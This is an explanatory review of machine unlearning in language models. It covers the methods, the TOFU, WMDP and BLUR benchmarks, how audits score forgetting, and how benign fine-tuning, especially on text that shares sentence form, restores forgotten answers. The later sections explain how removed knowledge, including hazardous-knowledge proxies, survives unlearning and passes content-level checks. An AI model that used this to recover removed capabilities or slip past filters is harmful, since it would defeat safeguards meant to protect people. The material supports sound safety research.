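# Evaluating machine unlearning in language models: what checks of content miss

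## How unlearning is done and how a forget-set audit checks it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. People want to do this with large language models for several reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Newspapers and authors have sued over copyrighted text used in training. Some researchers want to remove knowledge that would help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

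Erasing a text from a neural network is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training slightly changes millions or billions of numbers for every text. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out that one example's effect on those numbers is hard to trace afterwards.

The forget set is the data a model should lose, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge it should keep. An unlearning method turns the base model into the unlearned model. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ the remaining data, and $A$ the randomized training algorithm. The retrained model is $A(D_r)$.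 Unlearning is exact when the parameters of the unlearned model have the same probability distribution as those of $A(D_r)$. A practical audit can compare the two models only on a finite list of prompts, and agreement on those prompts does not meet this definition.

Retraining would trivially satisfy the definition, but almost nobody can afford it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU* that a language model embodies millions of dollars' worth of data and computation, while a request to be forgotten may concern one person. The next request would require another full training run. Even a developer who could afford to retrain might not know what data to leave out. Xu and colleagues observe that a request may name a fact or a skill instead of a set of documents, and the fact may come from records that nobody has identified. Retrained models therefore exist mostly in small experiments,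 where the researchers put the knowledge into the model themselves.

### The methods

The unlearning methods discussed here all fine-tune the base model, briefly continuing its training with a new objective. Usually one part of the objective changes the model's behavior on the forget set and another preserves its behavior on the retain set. Below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$.

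Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

An answer's log-probability has no lower bound. Cutting the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the log-probability as much as cutting it from one to one in a thousand, so training keeps changing the model after it has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model drifts far from where it started, loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

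Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{base}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient from gradient ascent by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{base}^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so examples the model has already unlearned have little further effect on the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's drift from its starting point grows linearly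 with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

KL regularisation can be added to either of these methods, giving GA+KL and NPO+KL. It penalises the model when its next-word predictions on the retain set move away from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the two probability distributions are. A simpler alternative is to continue ordinary training on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues tried this with NPO and were surprised to find that, up to a point, it improved forgetting as well as general abilities. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the answer templates while the NPO term removes the specific facts. When asked about a forgotten author, their model gave a fluent but wrong answer in much the same sentence pattern as before.

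SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, who tested it on image classifiers, treats the base model as a teacher and a copy of it as a student that should disobey on selected topics. If $d(x)$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's outputs on $x$, and $\ell$ the ordinary training loss, the student minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[d(x)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[d(x)].$$

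Optimising the forget and retain objectives at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set, which moves the model away from the teacher, and a pass over the retain set, which moves it back. It finishes with a few extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes on its way to an answer, rather than the answers themselves. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as pushing the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ and keeping those for retain-set text close to their values in the base model. Later papers credit the method to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. One version of that paper describes a similar method called CUT,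 which uses a more meaningful direction. It takes the activations for a prompt telling the model that it is a novice at some subject and subtracts those for a prompt telling it that it is an expert.

Training the model to refuse is the simplest method. Maini and colleagues replaced every answer in the forget set with "I do not know the answer" or one of a hundred variants, and trained on those pairs together with the retain set. This objective trains the model to stop stating the fact but doesn't require it to lose the fact. Xu and colleagues use a separate term, behavioural suppression, for an intervention that blocks an output while its source may remain recoverable. The refusals also spread beyond the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way claimed not to know the answers to commonsense questions.

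### The test beds

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. In the first attempt, the authors were mostly born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so the researchers specified birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and title words in advance. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this data. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent). Retraining a model without those authors takes little compute because it only requires a second fine-tuning run on the remaining pairs.

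WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models already have, using several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports using a biology test set of 1,273 questions. Li and colleagues chose questions close to hazardous knowledge and removed the most sensitive ones. Unlearning should lower accuracy towards 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, without harming the model's other abilities. After unlearning with CUT, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, though its scores on the virology and computer-security parts fell sharply.

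*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, tried to remove the fictional universe of Harry Potter from a language model. The base model completed a sentence about Harry's two best friends with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the unlearned model completed it with a talking cat and a dragon. The RWKU benchmark similarly targets knowledge of famous real-world entities. MUSE targets specific news articles and copyrighted books, and checks the model for knowledge of them, memorised passages and signs that the texts were in the training data.

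*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) sorts these benchmarks by where the knowledge came from. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers inject it by fine-tuning, whereas WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter start from off-the-shelf models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) draws a related distinction between removing the influence of a particular data set and removing a whole concept or capability. TOFU and the news half of MUSE roughly test the first, and WMDP tests the second. The difference determines what an audit can compare the unlearned model against. When researchers know exactly which data to leave out, they can retrain a model without it. For WMDP they can't, so the auditor has to use chance accuracy as the target.

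### One audit, step by step

A forget-set audit judges unlearning by the model's answers to questions drawn from the forget set. TOFU's audit is the most fully specified. Its 10 per cent split has 20 authors to forget and 400 questions about them. The base model is Meta's open model Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all 200 authors, and the retrained model is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on only the other 180. One of the 20 could be, for example, Carmen Montenegro, an invented novelist.

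The auditor asks the unlearned model the original question, "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The stored answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The model replies by choosing the most probable word at each step. The reply's ROUGE-L recall score is the share of the stored answer's words that appear in it in the same order, so a perfect repetition scores 1. If the model repeats the stored answer but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", it has lost the fact but still scores 0.8, because eight of the ten words match. The score depends on wording as well as knowledge. Llama-2-7B averaged 0.36 on TOFU answers before it had seen any of them, and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

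The auditor next computes the probability of the stored answer $a$ given the question $q$, because a model may give a wrong answer and still assign the right one nearly as high a probability. To avoid penalizing long answers, the auditor uses $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer.

The Truth Ratio compares the right answer with wrong ones. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence that the model saw, so Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the right answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and set it against five false answers $\hat{a}$ in the same format ("... is Romance"):

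$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

If the base model gives the paraphrase of the true answer a probability of 0.60 per token and the false answers an average of 0.15, the ratio of false to true is 0.25, and the model is much more likely to produce the true answer. If unlearning changes these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the model is only slightly more likely to produce the true answer than a false one.

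How high should it rise? The audit leaves that to the retrained model. It computes the 400 Truth Ratios for the unlearned model and another 400 for the retrained model, and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between their cumulative distributions,

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|,$$

and the test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. A high value means that the test cannot tell the two models apart. Overshooting also counts as failure, which is sensible for privacy: as Kurmanji and colleagues explain, a model that does conspicuously badly on some examples gives away that somebody had them removed.

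The pass mark is a convention. Maini and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the customary 0.05, while Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, apply a stricter rule that requires p above 0.1. The choice can change a verdict. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison of seven methods on Llama 3, FLAT reached 0.084, which passes at 0.05 but fails at 0.1. Only their own method, UNLEARN, passed at 0.1, with 0.257. NPO got 0.029, which fails at both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported a value above 0.05 for NPO with a retain term, on the same split but with a different model, so a pass should be attributed to a particular run and setup more than to the method.

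The size of the forget set matters at least as much, and a pass on the 1 per cent split, which covers only two authors, is weak evidence. By Maini and colleagues' formula, p stays above 0.1 with 400 questions as long as the gap $D$ is below about 0.087. With the 40 questions of the 1 per cent split, a gap of 0.27 still passes. Their base model, with no unlearning, had a p-value of around $10^{-19}$ on the 400 questions and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the 40.

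In the same set of checks, a plain Llama-2-7B that had not been trained on any of the 200 authors failed on the 10 per cent split, with a forget quality of 0.003. It failed even though it had no information about the 20 forgotten authors, presumably because it had not learned the style of TOFU answers, which the retrained model had learned from the other 180. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the retrained model, and ignorance of the facts is only part of that resemblance.

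In the last step, the auditor measures the model's utility by computing ROUGE-L, probability and Truth Ratio on three further sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts, and taking the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A single very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31 and an average of 0.81. This step guards against a model passing because it no longer works, since Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may rate true and false answers as equally unlikely and so resemble the retrained model. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison, gradient ascent ended with a utility of zero and also failed the KS test.

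### Checks of content, and what a pass is worth

Auditors choose the questions in this audit according to whom they concern, and the verdict depends on whether the model still favours the facts about those people. This is a content-level check, meaning any audit or data filter based only on which people, facts or topics a text is about.

Such checks are used for the measurement just described and for screening new training data. A developer or customer may fine-tune an unlearned model, and even harmless-looking data can bring forgotten answers back. An obvious precaution is to list the forgotten names and subjects and drop any training example that touches on them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, quote TOFU questions that show how this would work. If the forget set includes Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author born in Kuwait City, the filter would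 reject a question about the city where he was born but let through one asking for the full name of an author born in Taipei. The decision does not depend on the question's sentence form, meaning its wording pattern apart from whom it is about.

An unlearned model that passes the audit shows no detectable preference for the truth, on the questions as worded, beyond what a model trained without the forget set would show, and it still works on other material. Lizzo and Heck call this behavioural forgetting. They distinguish it from information inaccessibility, which would mean that nobody could recover the information by any of a stated range of means, and they hold that no empirical test can certify inaccessibility. Even for behavioural forgetting, a pass means only that the audit found no difference between the two models, and it is stronger evidence when the forget set is large.

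The first argument for relying on such audits despite their limits is that they take relatively little computation. A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 proposed a more thorough test, which compares the outputs of many unlearned and retrained models example by example. Its guidelines called for more than 500 copies of the model, which is not feasible for language models. TOFU needs one retrained model and a few hundred questions, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. They also cite a theoretical result by Thudi and colleagues that in certain scenarios no audit can establish unlearning, even with a record of the entire training run. If no audit can provide certainty, a partial test that is easy to run looks more reasonable.

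The audit is also repeatable because its questions, paraphrases and false answers are fixed. Two laboratories can score the same model and compare results, and a developer can rerun the test after every update. The questions come from the data that someone asked to have removed, so that person could read them and see what the developer checked. A failure is more conclusive than a pass, because if a model with its general abilities intact still prefers the true answers, the information is still there and no further test is necessary. The audit has been useful in this way, since none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried produced a usable model that passed.

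Lizzo and Heck accept that a fixed test may be all that is practical when broader testing requires too many resources, but they argue that its results then support claims only about that test. How much this limit matters depends on the reason for the deletion. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, observe that copyright protects the exact form of a text but not the facts in it, so a test for verbatim passages may be enough to show compliance. Privacy is harder to test because disclosing a sensitive fact about a person is harmful however the model words it.

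## Recovery after harmless fine-tuning, and the explanation by topic

Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten answers after an unlearned model has passed its audit. If the new training data contains those answers, the model will learn them again, which is little evidence about how well the unlearning worked. Benign relearning is the return of forgotten answers after fine-tuning on data that does not contain them. In that case, the answers must have survived in the model.

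In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two cases. Lynch and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned an unlearned model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the questions they then asked it. Hu, Fu and colleagues required that the relearning set (the data for the later fine-tuning) contain no answers to the target questions, which are the questions whose forgotten answers the test tries to recover.

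### What came back

Their clearest case uses text from a novel. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite them, and then unlearned the same paragraphs. For the relearning set, they asked GPT-4 for at least a thousand words of general information about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which covers birthdays, wands and friendships and contains none of the novel's text. They then gave the model the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and scored its continuations against the real ones with a version of ROUGE-L that also penalises superfluous words.

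Before unlearning, the model scored 0.84. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.19, and fine-tuning on the character facts raised it back to 0.78. The same fine-tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72 after NPO, from 0.01 to 0.51 after GA+KL, and from 0.03 to 0.44 after SCRUB. Given the start of a sentence about owls carrying letters from Ron and somebody else, the relearned model finished it word for word. It continued another passage incorrectly, but the continuation included text memorised from elsewhere in the excerpt, which is a sign that the paragraphs were still stored.

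As a control, Hu, Fu and colleagues used the same character facts to fine-tune a Llama-2-7b that had never memorised the paragraphs. It scored 0.141, against 0.145 without any fine-tuning, so the facts alone taught it nothing about the novel's wording. The test was small, and the researchers had trained the other model to memorise the paragraphs shortly before unlearning them, so the exact scores may not carry over to text that a model learned in ordinary training.

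The researchers ran a second experiment on WMDP, where the knowledge comes from ordinary training. GPT-4 wrote general background on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions, and a second GPT-4 pass removed anything that answered them. They then asked the model 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, between 1.06 and 2.19 after unlearning with five methods, and between 4.97 and 6.2 after relearning on the background text.

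This evidence is weaker in two ways. The control using a model that lacks the knowledge was run for TOFU and Harry Potter but not WMDP, so for WMDP the claim that the relearning set contained no answers depends on GPT-4's filtering. The grades also depend on fluency, not just knowledge. Many of the unlearned model's replies were strings of repeated fragments, so its grades would improve even if it recovered only the ability to write English. Multiple-choice accuracy depends less on fluency, and it also rose, from 24.7 per cent (the level of guessing) to 47.8 per cent in the model unlearned by gradient ascent.

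With RMU, relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31 to 48 per cent, close to the original 52, but the grade for written replies rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, because the model mostly kept repeating one token. When the researchers first zeroed the layer that RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, the grade rose to 4.84. An auditor who looked only at the written replies after ordinary fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

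### Why relatedness looked like the cause

Hu, Fu and colleagues explain recovery by associations that unlearning leaves intact. Most of the methods work on a loss that averages over the words of each forgotten text,

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the words before $x_i$. Unlearning makes each word less likely given the words before it. Nothing in this objective breaks the link between two words that often occur together, so when fine-tuning makes one of them likely again, the other may follow.

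They tested the idea on lists of common first names. The model memorised the lists, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark", and then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. The relearning set consisted of the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. After 17 steps of fine-tuning, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had originally occurred seven times, in 23 per cent of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once.

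If fine-tuning restores unlearned content through associations, related text should restore more of it than unrelated text. Two small comparisons fit this prediction. In the name experiment, lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while women's names restored it 20 per cent of the time and gibberish 9 per cent. On WMDP, relevant background text raised multiple-choice accuracy to 47.8 per cent, while gibberish left it at 25.1 per cent.

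Both comparisons also included text in another language, with opposite results. Relevant background in German worked almost as well on WMDP as the English version (43.8 per cent), which is hard to attribute to shared English phrasing. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair only 9 per cent of the time, no better than gibberish, even though it contained the name that was supposed to trigger the memory.

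### BLUR's three tiers

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a benchmark called BLUR, which grades relearning sets by how close they are to the forgotten topic. For Harry Potter, the closest tier has character descriptions like those in the earlier experiment. For WMDP, it has GPT-written background like that used earlier, and for RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, it has text about films and celebrities loosely connected to them. The middle tier has text about wizards and magic for Harry Potter, college biology for WMDP and popular car brands for RWKU. The bottom tier is the same 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin used as filler text, for all three. Hu, Kale and colleagues left out TOFU because they found it hard to grade relatedness among invented people.

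The score is ROUGE-L recall, as in TOFU's audit, but the reference is the base model's own answer instead of a stored one. The table shows Hu, Kale and colleagues' results for three unlearning methods.

| Benchmark | Method | Unlearned | Close | Middle | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
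| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

Of the three texts, the close text did best in eight of the nine rows, and Lorem Ipsum did worst in all nine. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the close text recovered 0.2 and Lorem Ipsum almost nothing. Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that the amount recovered "seems to be correlated with the relevance" of the text. They also write that every relearning set improved the score on every benchmark, but in their own results Lorem Ipsum lowered the RWKU score for all three methods.

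The RWKU results also fit poorly with the explanation by topic. Text about car brands has almost nothing to do with Stephen King or Van Gogh, yet fine-tuning on it led to about as much recovery as fine-tuning on text about celebrities in models unlearned with gradient ascent, and slightly more in those unlearned with NPO. Both texts are ordinary factual English, whereas Lorem Ipsum, the bottom tier, is not English. The drop from the upper tiers to the bottom one might therefore reflect the difference between prose and nonsense rather than a difference in topic.

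Some of the recovery on WMDP may also come from the model regaining fluent English. After gradient ascent, its answers to the forgotten questions were close to gibberish, with a perplexity of 229, against 1.5 for the base model's answers. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a reference model, here the base model.) This explanation hardly applies to Harry Potter, where perplexity after gradient ascent was only 1.8.

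The Harry Potter results have a different weakness, because BLUR's close text isn't always benign. For a separate experiment, Yoon and colleagues picked ten Harry Potter trivia questions from the forget set, and they found full or partial answers to five of them in the close text. BLUR's own questions include one about Harry's birthday, and the text gives the date. This leak doesn't affect the earlier experiment with the novel, where the target was the exact wording of passages. But some of BLUR's highest scores may reflect answers the model learned from the close text rather than recovered.

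### The same comparison with equal steps

Yoon and colleagues' main objection is that the models trained for different numbers of steps. BLUR measures recovery after one epoch, a single pass through the relearning set. With $N$ examples and a batch size of $B$, one epoch makes $\lceil N/B \rceil$ updates to the model, so a larger set produces more updates. Because the tiers differ in size, a higher score for the close text could mean only that the model had more training on it.

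They also found that recovery fluctuates and may peak in the middle of a run, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak for one text and catch it for another. Hu, Fu and colleagues had seen similar fluctuations on TOFU when they fine-tuned the unlearned model on other parts of the forget set. Asked for a second book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, their model named a wrong title after 15 steps, the right one after 30 and another wrong one after 48.

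Yoon and colleagues therefore gave every tier the same number of steps, measured the score $s(t)$ after each step $t$, and reported the best one,

$$\max_{t \le T} s(t),$$

with $T$ set to 9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU. They used gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without the KL term. Most of BLUR's ordering disappeared. In many cases the middle text came close to the close text, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum recovered about as much as the other two. They conclude that topic is not the main driver of benign relearning and propose syntactic similarity, the degree to which texts share sentence form, in its place.

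For the close and middle texts on WMDP after NPO, the change fairly clearly comes from choosing the best step rather than from equalizing the number of steps. The two sets happened to get the same number of updates in one epoch, so unequal training cannot explain why the close text was still ahead at the end of it. That lead shrinks under the new rule only because the middle text was ahead after two steps, and the rule counts that earlier result.

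Reporting a maximum also favors noisy runs. Suppose a text has no effect and the score only varies around a constant with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 will be about $1.0\sigma$ above the constant on average, the best of 9 about $1.5\sigma$ and the best of 30 about $2.0\sigma$. The inflation is therefore largest for Harry Potter, where Lorem Ipsum caught up, because it has the longest run and the fewest questions (200, against 1,210 for WMDP and 1,702 for RWKU).

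Noise probably isn't the full explanation even there. The rule raises the scores of every tier, so it distorts the comparison only if one run is noisier than another. To close the gap of 0.2 that BLUR found between the close text and Lorem Ipsum, the Lorem Ipsum scores would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1 while the others did not vary, which is a lot for an average over 200 questions. Reporting the whole curve for each text, over several runs, would settle the matter better than any single number.

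The short budgets are a more serious limitation. With batches of 16, four steps on RWKU cover 64 examples and nine steps on WMDP cover 144. If the close text keeps restoring answers after the others have levelled off, these runs are too short to show it. For the smallest sets, using equal steps means too many passes over the same text. If each paragraph of Lorem Ipsum counts as one example, 20 paragraphs fill two batches, and 30 steps make 15 passes. Few people would fine-tune a model that way by accident. Using the result from the best step suits an attacker who checks the model after every update and can recognise the right answer, while BLUR's single pass is closer to what an ordinary customer would do.

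### What remains of the explanation by topic

BLUR's results still show that harmless text can bring forgotten answers back under several unlearning methods. They also support the prediction that, after one pass through datasets like these, text close to the forgotten topic will usually restore the most. The re-run doesn't contradict this prediction, because it changed how much training was done and when recovery was measured. It also did not test SCRUB. Yoon and colleagues report that Lorem Ipsum matched meaningful text only on Harry Potter, so meaningless text may well restore less on the other two benchmarks.

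Later work gives some independent support to the explanation by topic. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned WMDP with methods similar to RMU. A small number of samples relevant to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant samples did not. However, relevant biology samples also restored forgotten cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. Topic would have to be defined very loosely to cover both subjects, and a filter built on a list of forgotten subjects would have to be just as loose.

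Recovery can also happen with no shared topic. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on well-known facts that overlapped with neither the forget set nor the retain set. One model had been unlearned with NPO+SAM, a variant of NPO designed to prevent benign relearning, but its score on the forgotten material still rose to 58 per cent.

Fine-tuning on a related topic therefore seems to help recovery without being necessary for it. BLUR cannot show how much a related topic helps, because its tiers differ in length, language and leaked answers as well as in topic. Isolating the effect would require some relearning sets that keep the topic but change the sentence form, and others that keep the sentence form but change the topic.

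## Recovery through shared sentence form

Yoon and colleagues built pairs of relearning sets to separate the effect of topic from that of wording. In each pair, one set covers the forgotten people or subjects but words its questions differently from the target questions. The other keeps the wording of the forgotten material but changes the subject. The sets that kept the wording restored far more of the forgotten material, and the researchers concluded that shared sentence form is the "primary driver" of benign relearning.

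### A score for sentence form

Their measure of syntactic similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance $d(u, v)$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text $u$ into text $v$. They divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

$$S(u, v) = 1 - \frac{d(u, v)}{\max(|u|, |v|)}.$$

The phrases "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" are both 12 characters long, and turning Oslo into Rome takes four substitutions, so the score is $1 - 4/12 = 0.67$. Two TOFU questions ask for an author's full name in the same words, but one gives a birth date in Kuwait City and the other a birth date in Copenhagen. They are 78 characters long and 21 edits apart, so their score is 0.73. To compare whole data sets, the researchers average the score over all pairs of sentences.

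Character edits are a crude measure of syntax. "Born in Ouagadougou" has the same grammar as "born in Oslo" but scores only 0.53 against it, because the city's name is longer. A difference in length also caps the score, so a 50-character sentence cannot score above 0.33 against a 150-character one, however similar their grammar. Unrelated texts still score above zero, because any two long strings of letters have some letters in the same order. For example, Lorem Ipsum scores 0.18 against questions about Harry Potter.

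Yoon and colleagues therefore checked their sets with two other measures that ignore spelling. The first replaces each word with its word class before comparing sentences, so "born in Oslo" and "born in Ouagadougou" become identical. The second builds a parse tree for each sentence, which shows how its words group into phrases, and counts the fragments that two trees share.

### Asking for a forgotten author's name

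The main experiment uses TOFU's 5 per cent split. The base model is Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on all 200 invented authors, and the researchers made it unlearn ten of them with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The target questions give an author's birthplace and usually a birth date, and ask for the full name. One asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City in 1956, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The reported scores are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests ten target questions, one per author.

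The topic set contains the remaining questions about the same ten authors, roughly 190 of them, on matters such as birthplace, genre, awards and influences. The same-form set asks for the full names of retained authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who was born in Taipei. All three measures put the same-form set much closer to the target questions:

| Measure | Topic set | Same-form set |
|---|---|---|
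| Character edits | 0.235 | 0.451 |
| Word classes | 0.338 | 0.637 |
| Parse trees | 0.154 | 0.504 |

After fine-tuning the unlearned model on one of the sets, the researchers asked the target questions again and counted the replies that contained the author's exact full name. The table shows the share of names recovered in the run for which they report step-by-step figures. With batches of 16, one pass through 190 examples takes about twelve steps, so the four measurements fall near the ends of the first four passes.

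| Model and relearning set | 11 steps | 23 steps | 35 steps | 47 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, topic set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlearned, same-form set | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Retrained, either set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two looser measures, used because an exact match could hide near misses, gave similar results. The first compares the meaning of the model's replies with the base model's, using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. This similarity never rose above 0.03 with the topic set but reached 0.73 with the same-form set. For the second, GPT-4o judged whether each name had come back. It found none with the topic set and nine or ten out of ten with the same-form set from step 23 onwards.

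The control, in the last row of the table, is the retrained model, which had learned about the other 190 authors but never about these ten. Neither relearning set taught it any of the missing names, so the names that came back in the unlearned model must have survived unlearning. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a check that the relearning set looks harmless, because it would also show whether the model could guess a name from a birthplace. *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a position paper that shares two authors with the original study, asks researchers to make such comparisons generally, with a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute.

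The topic set used in the control contains some of the answers. One of its examples says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A person who had read that could make a good guess at the name of the author born there, but the retrained model could not, even after four passes. Examples of this kind give the name in the question, so the model only has to copy it into the answer and never has to produce it from a birthplace. The same-form set trains that step on other authors.

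The two sets differ in task as well as wording, and the topic set may have failed because its questions run in the wrong direction. Hu, Fu and colleagues used a different kind of question on TOFU and got a different result. Fine-tuning on other parts of the forget set did, at one point in the run, bring back the title of a book by the same author. Asking for other authors' names in quite different words could separate the effects of wording and task. If those questions worked as well as the copies, the task would matter more than the sentence form.

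Ten questions are enough to show that the two sets differed in this run. At the last reading, seven names came back after the same-form set and none after the topic set. If the sets were equally effective, the probability of all seven differences being in the same direction would be about 0.016. The size of the effect is much less certain, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.35 to 0.93. The drop from 0.8 to 0.7 is a single name. The questions are also nearly identical, so whatever restores one answer probably helps restore the others, and the ten together provide less information than ten unrelated questions would.

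The researchers ran one more test of whether the result depends on how they measure similarity. Under each of the three measures, they picked the 190 examples closest to the target questions and fine-tuned on those. This recovered between 0.6 and 0.8 of the names, and the results never differed by more than one name between measures. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the three sets probably consist largely of the same questions. TOFU has a limited number of questions that ask for an author's name, and any sensible measure would rank them at the top.

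### Other methods of unlearning and fine-tuning

The same-form set recovered names better than the topic set under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topic set recovered nothing however long fine-tuning continued, while the same-form set began restoring names after only a few updates. SCRUB made the names disappear sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but it was also the most vulnerable to recovery, since the same-form set restored the names completely.

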